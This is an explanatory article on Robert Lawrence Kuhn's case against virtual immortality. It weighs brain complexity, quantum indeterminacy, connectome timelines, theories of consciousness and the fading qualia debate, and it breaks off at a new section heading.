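# Robert Lawrence Kuhn on Virtual Immortality and Mind Uploading

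## What Kuhn means by virtual immortality

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying or transfer of a brain's patterns to another medium, usually a computer. Some futurists expect people to outlive their bodies this way, perhaps within decades. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, a broadcaster with a doctorate in brain research, calls that outcome virtual immortality. He would like it to happen but doubts that it will, mainly because he thinks its supporters assume an answer to the unsettled question of what consciousness is.

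Kuhn completed his doctorate in neurophysiology at UCLA's Brain Research Institute in 1968. The biography beside his *RLK Reflections* also lists corporate strategy and investment banking. He is best known for Closer To Truth, a public television series in which he interviews scientists and philosophers. He launched the series in 2000 and still hosts it.

Kuhn set out his argument in *The Singularity, Virtual Immortality and the Trouble with Consciousness*, a 2015 opinion piece for Live Science. Skeptic magazine printed a longer version, *Virtual Immortality* (Kuhn, 2016). In August 2024, Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology published his survey of theories of consciousness. Kuhn describes the survey in a short account with the same main title, *A Landscape of Consciousness* (2024), where he puts its length at about 175,000 words and lists virtual immortality among the questions it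 takes up. Closer To Truth now sorts about 500 theories of consciousness into 11 categories on a website. The site's page on uploading, also titled *Virtual Immortality*, is Kuhn's fullest statement of his argument and cites work from as late as 2026.

Kuhn repeats whole passages from one version to the next, but his attitude to the engineering has shifted. In 2015 he called himself a sceptic "not because I doubt the science" but because he questioned the philosophy. By 2016 he thought that futurists also badly underestimated the difficulty of the science, and he added the complexity of the brain and the indeterminacy of quantum physics as obstacles to consider before consciousness.

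### The definition

Virtual immortality, as defined on the website, is the theory that a person's entire first-person mental self can be transferred to a non-biological medium "with first-person perfection", and so live on after the body and brain are gone. Transferring only some memories and habits would not be enough, because the result must be conscious and must be the same person as before.

Kuhn's standard for virtual immortality has become stricter over time. In 2016 he asked what it would take to duplicate a brain so that nobody could distinguish its inner awareness from the original's. On the Closer To Truth page, he asks for awareness that is "actually identical" to the original's. Friends or doctors could look for differences between an upload and the person they knew, but no such test would show that two exactly similar minds are one person.

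Several terms recur in the debate, and writers often run them together.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-person awareness | What it is like, from the inside, to be a particular subject; Kuhn's private "I" | The smell of mothballs as you smell it |
| Mind uploading | Copying or transferring a brain's patterns into another medium, whether or not the person survives | A computer runs a model of a dead patient's brain |
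| AI consciousness | First-person awareness in an artificial, non-biological system | A robot space probe that feels something when it sees a star |
| Functionalism | The view that what a mental state does defines it, whatever the material | Pain is whatever state injury causes and makes a creature flinch |
| Computational functionalism | The view that the right computations are necessary and sufficient for consciousness | A computer performing the computations of a brain in pain would hurt |
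| Substrate independence | The claim that the same mind could exist in different materials | One mind, first in neurons and later in silicon |
| Philosophical zombie | A being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no inner experience | A double of you who winces at a burn and feels nothing |
| Personal identity | What makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another | Whatever connects an old woman with the schoolgirl in her photograph |
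| Duplicate | A perfect copy of a person's brain or mind, made while the original may still exist | A second Kuhn, with the first still sitting in the next room |

Functionalism is far from the default view among brain scientists. In *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,657 neuroscientists, a small fraction of those they invited. About 64% agreed that all mental activity reduces to the functioning of the brain, but only 35% agreed that a human being is a set of functions which different physical substrates could implement. A person can believe that the mind is just the functioning of the brain and still doubt that it could run on anything else.

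Kuhn's definition rules out some things that people also call uploading or digital survival, most clearly a chatbot that imitates a dead person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The diary model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if a relative asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would most likely make something up, because the diary contains far less information than the diarist's brain.

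A stored brain scan has the opposite fault, since it might contain nearly everything but has no activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about brains preserved by a technique that keeps the fine structure but stops all activity. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that such a brain would hold enough information for an emulation. The median estimate that anyone could decode at least some long-term memories from it was similar, at 41%, but one cluster of answers was near 75% and another near 10%. Even the optimists were judging whether the record is good enough to build something from, and the record itself is not conscious.

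A conscious copy comes much closer to virtual immortality. If the emulation ran, felt, and remembered your childhood, it would be a case of AI consciousness, since a new subject would exist. Kuhn also requires that the original subject continue in the emulation, and his final doubt about uploading is that a new subject could exist without the original one continuing.

### The complexity of the brain

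Kuhn's argument from complexity is mostly a list of large numbers, which he calls very rough. He revised several of them between the Skeptic essay and the website.

| Quantity | Kuhn, 2016 | Closer To Truth page |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 85 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses, the junctions between neurons | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 500 to 1,000 trillion |
| Glial cells, which support neurons and also take some part in brain function | 1 to 5 trillion | 40 to 130 billion |
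| Proteins per neuron | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Wait for virtual immortality | centuries, if not millennia | centuries, if not millennia |

The figure for neurons barely changed, but the top of the new range for glial cells is about an eighth of the bottom of the old one. The lower bound for synapses and the figure for proteins both rose fivefold.

Kuhn says he does not know how much of this an upload would have to reproduce. The machinery that regulates breathing and digestion would have no use in silicon, but some theories hold that a sense of the body is part of normal thinking, in which case leaving it out would damage the mind. He also declines to guess how many specifications it would take to cover the more than 100 billion people who have ever lived, each passing through different states from moment to moment.

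This last step seems to be a mistake, because an uploader has to specify only one of the enormous number of possible minds. Similarly, a person could copy a single book in an afternoon, even though a library of every possible book would be too large to build.

Kuhn also wonders how anyone could read out all the detail non-invasively, in real time and all at once. Researchers who map a brain's wiring today do not attempt this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image each section with an electron microscope and use software to trace the neurons from one section to the next. A scan after death might be enough for someone who hopes to outlive the body.

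His worry still applies in another form. A wiring map shows how neurons connect but not how each one behaves. To learn that, researchers need recordings from living brains. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Coverage is about 80% in larval zebrafish and about half in the worm *C. elegans*, mostly at speeds too slow to detect individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect severe physical limits on recording whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future, so they want to use small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

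Kuhn accepts that the technology is possible in principle, so on his account complexity can delay virtual immortality but not rule it out.

### Quantum indeterminacy

The other obstacle would be more serious if it were real. Nobody can predict, even in principle, when a given radioactive atom will decay, and similarly unpredictable events occur in brains, so it seems that nobody could guarantee a perfect duplicate.

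Kuhn raises the problem of quantum indeterminacy but largely dismisses it, because such indeterminacies exist "in bricks just as well as in brains". His reasoning is sound. Quantum randomness threatens uploading only if it makes a difference at the level where thoughts and memories form. A builder can replace a brick without matching its atoms, because what the wall does doesn't depend on an exact match. Random quantum events also happen constantly in a living brain without turning its owner into someone else, so a copy that differed by a few such events would differ from the original no more than the original changes from one moment to the next.

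He adds that the vast majority of neuroscientists see no special role for quantum mechanics in the brain. The survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gives this some support. Asked what might be necessary for reading out a memory, beyond a static snapshot of the brain, 5.2% of respondents chose quantum-level properties and 46.5% chose changing patterns of neural activity. *Biostasis*, a 2024 review of research on preserving and reviving people, also says that emulation does not need to capture every detail down to atoms or quantum states.

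The survey question concerned memory, however, and consciousness could be different. The mathematician Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it arises from quantum events inside neurons. If they are right, the quantum level, which Kuhn sets aside, is the one that matters. Kuhn has become a little less sure about setting it aside. He treats quantum indeterminacy as not relevant in the 2016 essay and as "probably not relevant" on the website. In his account of the 2024 article, he writes that he had completely dismissed quantum theories of consciousness before working on the article shook him slightly.

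### Centuries or millennia

Kuhn asserts his time estimate without calculating it, and he gives no rate of progress or cost. He had already put it at "hundreds or thousands of years" in a 2015 essay that included no figures for the brain. He kept the same estimate when he later added figures, and again when he changed them. Only the verb has changed. In the two essays he writes that, if consciousness is entirely physical, the technology "might take" hundreds or thousands of years, and on the website he writes that it "would take" that long.

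The largest wiring map so far, by number of neurons, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues) presented it in September 2026, and MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* gives the count as 166,700 neurons. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 516,000 times as many. Kuhn's figure of 500 to 1,000 trillion connections in the human brain is roughly 4 to 8 million times the fly's 125 million.

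A half-million-fold increase is about 19 doublings. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the record in 2020 was half a fly brain, with 25,000 neurons, which implies a doubling roughly every 2.2 years since then. At that pace, a map the size of a human brain would arrive in the late 2060s. That date is unreliable because the trend is based on only two maps of the same species, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The calculation is more useful for showing how slow progress would have to be for the wait to last a thousand years, since each doubling would have to take more than fifty years.

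Cost and storage are also major obstacles, though they don't suggest that uploading is millennia away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. The raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), though the best compression methods have shrunk such data by a factor of up to 128. The largest human sample imaged at this resolution so far is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and experts have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Januszewski and Jain, who work on these maps at Google, say that modelling the whole human brain "remains out of reach".

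Emulation is further behind than mapping. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the fly's brain model has about 140,000 neurons, roughly one for every 614,000 in a human brain. The program passes signals between the virtual body and the brain model every 15 milliseconds. The neurons are highly simplified, learning and hormones are largely missing, and the team chose by hand how activity in a few output neurons should steer the body. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, generates the walking movements.

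Lifelike movement is weak evidence in such a system. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body, trained the two together, and found that the worm's wiring could drive the fly too. Work on people has hardly begun. Stanford researchers who want to build a "digital twin" of the human brain plan to spend five years collecting data, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

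In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked their neuroscientists when they expected the first successful emulation. The median answers were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Still, the human estimate of about a century is far shorter than Kuhn's "centuries, if not millennia". It is at the slow end of the range of several decades to a century or so that he attributes to the futurists he is arguing against.

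For Kuhn, virtual immortality requires the person to survive in the emulation. He could therefore accept 2125 as the date for a working emulation and still expect virtual immortality much later, or never. The reason for the extra delay would have to come from a theory of consciousness or personal identity rather than from the number of synapses.

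## Why virtual immortality depends on AI consciousness

An upload that felt nothing would be no use to someone who hoped to outlive their body. Kuhn therefore starts by asking whether any artificial system could have first-person awareness. If none could, even a complete copy of a brain's patterns in a machine would not preserve the private "I". On Closer To Truth, he calls AI consciousness "a necessary but not sufficient condition for virtual immortality".

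AI consciousness is not sufficient for virtual immortality because the upload must also be the original person. A robot that enjoys music is conscious, but building it brings back your grandmother only if she is the one enjoying the music.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne makes a similar distinction in a comment to Kuhn that appears in Closer To Truth's *AI Consciousness*. Swinburne thinks that a law of nature might make every sufficiently complicated computer-like system conscious, but that such a law could not determine which of the innumerable possible conscious beings a given system would become.

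If virtual immortality requires AI consciousness, as Kuhn argues, it can't be more probable than AI consciousness. Its probability is the probability of AI consciousness multiplied by the probability that, if machines can be conscious, an upload could be the original person. Someone who puts the first at 60% and the second at 50% should give virtual immortality a 30% chance. The same rule holds if we assume that a particular theory of consciousness is true, so we can check whether Kuhn's verdicts are consistent with each other.

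### Verdicts by theory of consciousness

Kuhn assumes in turn that each category of theory is correct and asks what would follow, without trying to settle which theory is true. The table gives his verdicts from the closing summaries of his two website pages, beside those from the 2016 essay, which Closer To Truth reprints. The descriptions mostly follow Closer To Truth's overview of the categories.

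| Category | Central idea | AI consciousness (website) | Virtual immortality (website) | Virtual immortality (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | Physical processes fully account for consciousness | Certain | Yes | Surely |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Brains alone produce mental states, but physical laws cannot fully explain them | Likely | Likely | Highly likely |
| Quantum | Quantum events play a necessary part in producing consciousness | Almost certain | Probably (with uncertainty) | Somewhat likely |
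| Information | Consciousness is an irreducible structure, such as the "qualia space" of integrated information theory | Possible | Missing | Possibly but uncertain |
| Panpsychism | Everything physical, down to single particles, has some trace of consciousness | Likely | Probably | Probably |
| Monism | Reality is one thing, and both mind and matter belong to it | Almost certain | Likely (some) | Not listed |
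| Dualism | Consciousness needs a nonphysical substance as well as a brain | Almost impossible | No (mostly) | No |
| Idealism | Consciousness is the ultimate reality | Almost certain | Likely | Doesn't matter |
| Anomalous and altered states | Near-death experiences, telepathy and the like may reveal a nonphysical consciousness | Possible | Not needed | Not listed |
| Challenge | Humans may never be able to explain consciousness | Unlikely | Missing | Not listed |
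| Phenomenology | Philosophers should describe experience as people live it, without assuming a physical basis | Missing | Missing | Not listed |

Kuhn's conclusions are firmest under materialism. If physical processes account for consciousness completely, then a machine with the right processes must be conscious, and Kuhn sees nothing that could rule out such a machine in principle. Some materialists think that only living things can be conscious, but he answers that engineers could create artificial life first, which would only delay conscious machines. He sees no barrier in principle to uploading either. However, if both conclusions are certain, the second number in the multiplication above must be 100%. That would mean that once machines can be conscious, a good enough upload is sure to be the original person, but Kuhn denies this in his own argument from duplicates.

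He breaks the rule once, on non-reductive physicalism. In the body of the uploading page, he calls virtual immortality "highly likely", while AI consciousness is only "likely". In the closing summaries, he rates both "likely", which the rule allows. The inconsistency is probably an editing slip. He rated both highly likely in 2016, and he seems to have lowered the verdict on AI consciousness on the website without revising the sentence about virtual immortality.

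This reasoning also has a gap. Kuhn says a perfect duplicate of the brain's physical states would automatically duplicate its mental states. That might be true of a second brain made of the same materials, but a computer's physical states are very different from a brain's. To reach his conclusion about uploading, Kuhn also needs functionalism, which he cited in 2016 as support for virtual immortality under the physicalist and quantum theories.

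Kuhn thinks quantum theories of consciousness favour conscious machines more than uploading. Quantum computers might supply the processes that produce awareness, but if consciousness is a quantum process, indeterminacy could prevent a perfect copy of a mind. His optimism about quantum computers does not fit the best-known quantum theory. Penrose argues that consciousness involves a process that no computation can reproduce, and a quantum computer still only computes, though it does some calculations much faster. Penrose's collaborator Hameroff suggests a different kind of device, perhaps one that uses carbon nanotubes.

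Kuhn leaves both questions open under information theories, because nobody knows whether technology could control something like qualia space. He says this in the text of the uploading page but leaves the category out of the closing summary, so the summary omits one of his less favourable verdicts. Giulio Tononi, the category's leading theorist, expects a simulated brain to be a zombie.

Virtual immortality has better prospects under panpsychism and monism. Panpsychists still have to explain how the faint awareness of many particles could combine into one mind, but Kuhn expects the combination to follow regular rules that engineers could learn. Under monism, the only possible obstacle he mentions is the involvement of God or something like God.

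Dualism is the main theory on which a copied brain would not be conscious, because it would lack the nonphysical part that consciousness needs. Kuhn makes an exception for emergent dualism, in which unknown laws generate a soul wherever matter is complex enough. A machine might then acquire a soul, but if Swinburne is right, no law could ensure that it was the soul of the person whose brain was copied.

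Kuhn's verdict on idealism has changed the most. In 2016 he wrote that uploading "doesn't matter" under idealism, because consciousness would exist without any physical basis and it was unclear what difference an upload would make. The verdict in the website's summary is "Likely", but "Undecided" would be more accurate, because in the text Kuhn repeats his old doubt, says he can argue both sides and adds that the probability of manipulating fundamental consciousness "does not feel high". Some idealists also reject his confidence about AI. Bernardo Kastrup calls conscious AI a fantasy, and Simon Duan thinks that nobody can engineer consciousness and that a machine could only receive it from us.

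Kuhn calls virtual immortality "not needed" under theories of anomalous and altered states because, in his view, most of them already offer some form of real immortality. He does not say whether uploading would work if these theories were true.

The challenge theorists in Closer To Truth's *Challenge Additional Theories* include the astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist Edward Witten, who both doubt that science will ever explain consciousness. Kuhn asks how we could engineer something we cannot understand. He gives no verdict on uploading, which by the rule could be "unlikely" at best. But copying something does not always require understanding it, as a scribe who knows no Greek could copy a Greek manuscript. Witten expects science to explain much of how the brain works and doubts only that it will explain why consciousness accompanies those workings. If he is right, engineers might reproduce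 the workings and get consciousness too, without knowing why.

Most of the verdicts favour uploading, yet Kuhn ends the essay and the website page by calling virtual immortality a pipe dream. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Not All Theories of Consciousness Are Created Equal*, a reply to the 2016 essay, calls this an odd conclusion. Counting verdicts proves little, however, because the theories may not be equally likely. Someone who is 80% sure of dualism and accepts Kuhn's "No" for it without exceptions can give virtual immortality at most a 20% chance, even if every other theory guarantees it.

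Kuhn declines to rank the theories. When pressed for his own hunch, he offers "something of a Dualism-Idealism mashup", which combines a "No" with a "Likely". The dualist half would explain some of his pessimism, but when he asks himself whether that pessimism makes him a dualist, he says he is not comfortable with the label.

### Whether uploading needs a conscious AI

Whether Kuhn's necessary condition is true depends on what counts as AI. If AI includes any artificial system, it includes a conscious brain emulation, and the condition is hard to deny. But many people now think of AI as something like a language model, which engineers train on text rather than copy from a brain. In that narrower sense the condition is false, because a detailed brain emulation could be conscious even if no language model were.

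Kuhn's wording has moved towards the narrower sense. In 2015, he required only that "physical manipulations alone" could recreate humanlike awareness. By 2016, he required that awareness to arise in "non-biological intelligences", and on the website he calls these "AI-empowered". He also suggests there that advances in AI language make both AI consciousness and virtual immortality more likely, to the extent that language is part of the essence of consciousness.

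In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, participants judged brain simulations the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle. Yet their median estimate of the chance that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation was only 15%, compared with 50% for a machine learning system such as a language model. These answers are consistent because brain simulations could also take longer to build.

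Failing to find consciousness in language models would therefore be weak evidence against uploading. Suppose you give language models a 5% chance of ever being conscious and brain emulations a 60% chance. AI consciousness in the broad sense is then at least 60% likely, and the low figure for language models does not limit the chance of virtual immortality. Finding a conscious language model would be much more informative, because it would show that an ordinary computer can support consciousness.

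In its reply, the Brain Preservation Foundation treats the consciousness of an uploaded brain as an easier question than that of an AI with an alien structure. We know from our own case that awareness accompanies a system that shares information widely across the brain and uses it to plan and control behaviour. An exact emulation would keep that organisation, whereas the AI would have much less in common with us. This argument works only if consciousness depends on the brain's organisation and not on its material. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, still says that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

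Kuhn writes that if his awareness could survive duplication, it could go into "a new biological body", which would not require a conscious machine. A technician who grew a second brain with the same patterns as the first might produce a conscious person even if no computer could ever feel anything. This would not be virtual immortality as Kuhn defines it, because the new medium would be biological, but someone who only wanted to survive would have little reason to care. Growing a brain is a physical manipulation, so the 2015 version of the condition covers this case, which makes it the better version.

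### Real and apparent awareness

Kuhn argues that once AI is advanced enough, science could never distinguish real awareness from apparent awareness, even in principle. A robot with no inner life would behave just like a conscious one and insist it was conscious too. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano told him that we attribute consciousness to other people through a kind of gut feeling, and will inevitably have the same feeling about robots. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth likewise warns that AI systems may give a "powerful and perhaps impenetrable appearance" of consciousness.

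Faced with the same uncertainty, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas instead argues that interaction is our only evidence of anyone's consciousness, so demanding more from a machine would be arbitrary. If a machine behaved like a conscious person, he would apply the same standard to both.

According to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that no available test can settle whether an AI is conscious. Kuhn rules out every conceivable test, whichever theory of consciousness is true. He goes too far, since researchers can also look inside a machine. Closer To Truth describes a 2023 report in which Patrick Butlin and colleagues used scientific theories of consciousness to list properties that would indicate it, then checked AI systems for them. They concluded that no system at the time was conscious but saw no obvious barrier to building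 one that could be.

Butlin and colleagues assumed computational functionalism, so their method cannot persuade someone who rejects that view. Nobody yet knows which theory of consciousness is true, but if we did, inspecting a machine could settle whether it is conscious. Integrated information theory, for example, includes a mathematical measure that depends on a system's physical causes and effects, and in principle an engineer could apply it to a robot's hardware. Researchers might establish the right theory by studying people, who can report their experiences, and then apply it to machines.

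Until someone does, early uploads could not reassure anyone considering the procedure. An uploaded neighbour might say that it had worked perfectly, but a zombie copy would say the same.

### Conscious robots in space

Kuhn holds that a difference can matter even if nobody can detect it, and he is right. If a building is on fire, it matters whether someone is inside, even if nobody can find out.

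Kuhn's main example is the settlement of space. In *When Robots Colonize the Cosmos, Will They Be Conscious?*, he predicts that the first colonizers will be robots rather than humans, and that they will eventually build copies of themselves and spread. He argues that if they felt nothing, they would have less intrinsic worth, and the universe would be worse for it even if they reached every object in it. He never shows that awareness has objective worth, and he often introduces the idea with an "if". The idea is still appealing, because a probe without awareness could not enjoy anything it found.

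Kuhn also asks whether some kinds of thinking require awareness. If they do, that would undermine his claim that no test could detect awareness, because an unconscious robot would fail a well-chosen task that required such thinking. In 2015 he allowed that any differences between conscious and unconscious robots might be too subtle to detect. That would protect his claim, but then it is hard to see what practical advantage awareness would give a robot.

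Kuhn concludes that if robots can never be conscious, people may have a stronger moral duty to settle space themselves. If robots can be conscious, he sees less reason to send fragile human bodies, and uploaded people might travel inside the robots. But if no test could show whether robots are conscious, whoever planned the settlement would have to weigh the risk of filling the universe with machines that feel nothing against the cost and danger of sending living people, whose consciousness hardly anyone doubts.

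## Whether a mind can move to another material

Uploading requires substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could exist in different materials. What must stay the same when the material changes is usually taken to be the system's functional organisation. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes an organisation by listing a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states and any inputs lead to the next states and to outputs. The list leaves out what the parts are made of, so a silicon machine could in principle have the organisation of a brain.

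Chalmers defends a principle of organizational invariance, according to which any system with the same organization as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind. The organization must be described in enough detail to determine how the system would behave. The two systems must also be in matching states, since a sleeping duplicate of you wouldn't share your waking experiences.

Mogensen (2024) points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this principle is weaker than it looks. It covers only what would follow if a silicon system had a brain's organisation. Perhaps none could, because the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to work together in that way. The principle could then be true and still not help anyone who wanted to be uploaded.

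Kuhn defines functionalism more loosely, as the theory that mechanisms matter more than mediums. In his 2016 Closer To Truth essay, he writes that functionalism would apply to four of his nine theories: materialism, epiphenomenalism (on which consciousness is real but has no effects), non-reductive physicalism and quantum consciousness. He excludes panpsychism, dualism and idealism, and is unsure about two theories that add a new force or a new kind of space to physics.

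This list is doubtful in two places. Kuhn describes identity theory, on which mental states literally are physical states, as a preferred form of materialism. But if pain is a certain kind of activity in neurons, a silicon chip can't be in pain, so some materialists have to reject functionalism. Chalmers's principle doesn't require materialism. Experience could be something beyond the physical world, and a law of nature could link it to the right organisation. A panpsychist could accept such a law.

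### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In a thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a silicon chip. Sensors on the chip pick up the electrical and chemical signals that used to reach the neuron. The chip computes what the neuron would have done and sends the same signals to the neighbouring cells, so you behave as you did before. The surgeon then replaces the neuron next to it, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. The surgeon continues until no neurons are left.

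Kuhn assumes everyone would agree that the first chip makes no difference to consciousness. He then asks about a billion chips, ten billion, and a whole brain of them. Consciousness might fade, vanish all at once or stay as it was.

Chalmers argues that it would stay as it was. He calls his argument the fading qualia argument, after the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. It has six steps:

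1. Suppose that the finished silicon system, Robot, has your organisation but feels nothing.
2. Somewhere between you and Robot, then, consciousness must either stop suddenly or fade.
3. If it stopped suddenly, the surgeon could switch a whole field of rich experience off and on by swapping a single neuron back and forth. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
4. If it faded, someone halfway along the series, called Joe, would have dim experiences. At a basketball game he might see a tepid pink where you would see bright red. But he has your organisation, so he would say that the red was bright, and believe it.
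5. Joe would then be conscious, rational and paying attention, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. We know of no such person, and it is hard to believe that there could be one.
6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore probably false, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument and accepts that an opponent could still believe in Joe. The argument also leaves open whether Robot's experiences are the same as yours, since Robot might see blue where you see red. Chalmers has a second argument against that possibility. If colours did change along the series, the surgeon could find two stages, differing in at most a tenth of the brain, at which the same apple would look noticeably different. She could then install the silicon version of that part in your head as a backup, with a switch. Each time she flipped the switch, the apple would look a different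 colour to you, but you would notice nothing.

Kuhn's definition of virtual immortality requires both arguments to succeed, because an upload's awareness must be identical to the original's. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now thinks the fading argument is stronger than the argument for exact sameness.

### Searle, Block and Tye

The philosopher John Searle imagined a worse outcome, in which your experience shrinks as the chips go in but your behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to shout that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say that you see something red.

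Chalmers replies that nothing in your head could be producing this horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if the surgeon had never touched you, and Searle doesn't think the chips have new beliefs of their own. Your horror would have to arise without any cause in your brain, which Searle could hardly accept, since he thinks brain processes cause consciousness. The reply works against Searle, but not against someone who thinks the patient would lose experience without realising it.

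The philosopher Ned Block thinks that experience depends on our biological machinery, and he disputes step 5. Chalmers says that Joe's mind is in good working order because it has the same organisation as yours. As Mogensen reports, Block objects that this begs the question. If silicon has dimmed Joe's experience, then his introspection is misfiring, which we could reasonably call a malfunction. Some real people are this badly wrong, such as patients with Anton syndrome, who insist that they can see although damage to the brain's visual areas has left them blind. Chalmers answers that such patients are no longer fully rational, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Block's objection seems fair to methodical doubters of step 5, but it shows only that Joe's very strange case is possible.

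Mogensen suggests how someone with a biological view could avoid accepting a case like Joe's. If an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, the pattern continues as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still brain activity, because there is no sharp line between a brain and something else. Halfway through, there might be no fact about whether the patient has the original bright experience or none at all. At no stage would anyone, like Joe, have a dim experience and mistake it for a bright one. Mogensen compares this to writing a sentence about bright yellow socks in fainter and fainter pencil, where the socks described stay just as bright.

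One objection to this proposal is that if the surgeon first replaced only the neurons that handle vision, we might expect the patient to go blind, keep hearing the crowd, and still claim to see. To avoid that result, Mogensen has to assume that each part of an experience is conscious only as part of the whole, and he considers this the greatest weakness of his reply. He also has to assume that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find hard to accept. He concludes only that we should be less confident that a very different material could support consciousness.

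The philosopher Michael Tye agrees with Chalmers. Kuhn reports on Closer To Truth that Tye considers four possible outcomes for the patient's experiences and beliefs and concludes that both would stay the same.

The operation would not settle the dispute, because Chalmers and Block would both expect the patient to report that nothing had changed.

### Kuhn's inference from the thought experiment

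Kuhn concludes that unless Chalmers and Tye are right, "virtual immortality would be impossible". This goes too far, because the thought experiment concerns silicon, while his definition allows any non-biological medium. Even if silicon dimmed experience, another non-biological material, such as Hameroff's carbon nanotubes, might not.

The inference also depends on Kuhn's demand for perfection. An upload that saw slightly duller colours than the original would fail by his definition. But cataracts also dull colours, and nobody thinks that a patient with cataracts has ceased to exist. Only a large loss of experience would clearly defeat the purpose of uploading.

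Even if Chalmers and Tye are right, uploading might not work. Their patient changes gradually and remains a single working system throughout, whereas most proposals for uploading involve scanning a brain and building a copy. Tye's paper is subtitled "the importance of history to phenomenology". If experience does depend on a system's history, a new copy might lack something that the patient keeps. A copy might also be conscious without being the same person. Engineers also might not be able to make the chips. Mogensen cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who sees serious difficulties in getting silicon parts and living neurons to interact without changing how the system works.

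The inference can also conflict with Kuhn's own "Yes" to virtual immortality under materialism. A materialist can agree with Block that experience depends on biology, and in that case Kuhn's inference makes virtual immortality impossible.

### Simulation and duplication

Most plans for uploading would use a computer program that models the brain, rather than a network of artificial neurons. Searle told Kuhn that a perfect simulation of a brain would no more be conscious than a perfect simulation of a rainstorm would make us wet. He thought a machine could be conscious if it had whatever power the brain uses to produce consciousness. An artificial heart pumps blood, and an aircraft flies without feathers because it has enough power to overcome gravity. But he thought running a program that describes the brain would not give a machine the power to produce consciousness.

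The rainstorm illustrates Searle's view well but is a poor argument for it. A simulated storm leaves the floor dry, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers, because adding numbers is a matter of organisation and being wet is not. Functionalists think consciousness is like addition, so Searle's comparison will convince only someone who already thinks consciousness is more like rain.

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a reason to agree with Searle. According to the theory, consciousness is a physical system's power over itself, meaning the extent to which its present state, taken as a whole, constrains its possible past and future states in a way that its separate parts do not. A program doesn't change this power very much, because the computer's transistors have the same connections whether it is modelling your brain or calculating your taxes. Tononi and the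 neuroscientist Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which does not bend space and time around the computer. Tononi therefore expects an upload to be "a perfect 'zombie'" that would act like you and fool your friends, although "you wouldn't be there".

The theory rules out uploading to ordinary computers, but it may not rule out other machines. Koch told Kuhn that the brain's material is not really critical, but the relations between its parts are. An engineer might therefore preserve a mind by building physical circuits with the brain's pattern of causes and effects. The surgeon's chips could conceivably meet this condition, even if a program that behaved identically did not.

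The case of Joe is still a problem for Tononi. Engineers could turn such a machine into an ordinary computer in small steps without changing its behaviour. If the original machine is conscious and the final computer is not, then somewhere along the way its experiences either fade without its knowing or stop suddenly. Tononi could accept one of these results, but he would have to give up the idea that rational people generally know what they are experiencing.

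Koch has changed his position on this question. In a Closer to Truth interview that Kuhn's website dates to 2012, he said, "I am a functionalist when it comes to consciousness." He thought that if scientists reproduced the brain's synapses and wiring in a computer at the right level of detail, the resulting "software construct" would be conscious. By 2024 he was writing that intelligence is computable "but consciousness is not". He considers the integrated information of digital computers negligible because a transistor exchanges electrons with only a handful of others, while a neuron can pass its signal to tens of thousands of other neurons.

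Koch reversed his position on whether a mind can be uploaded to a computer, though Closer To Truth says he "refined his views". Kuhn's 2016 essay still presents Koch as a functionalist, although in 2015 Koch and Tononi had published their denial that simulations are conscious. Both before and after the change, Koch said that consciousness needs no magical ingredient.

### If consciousness depends on life

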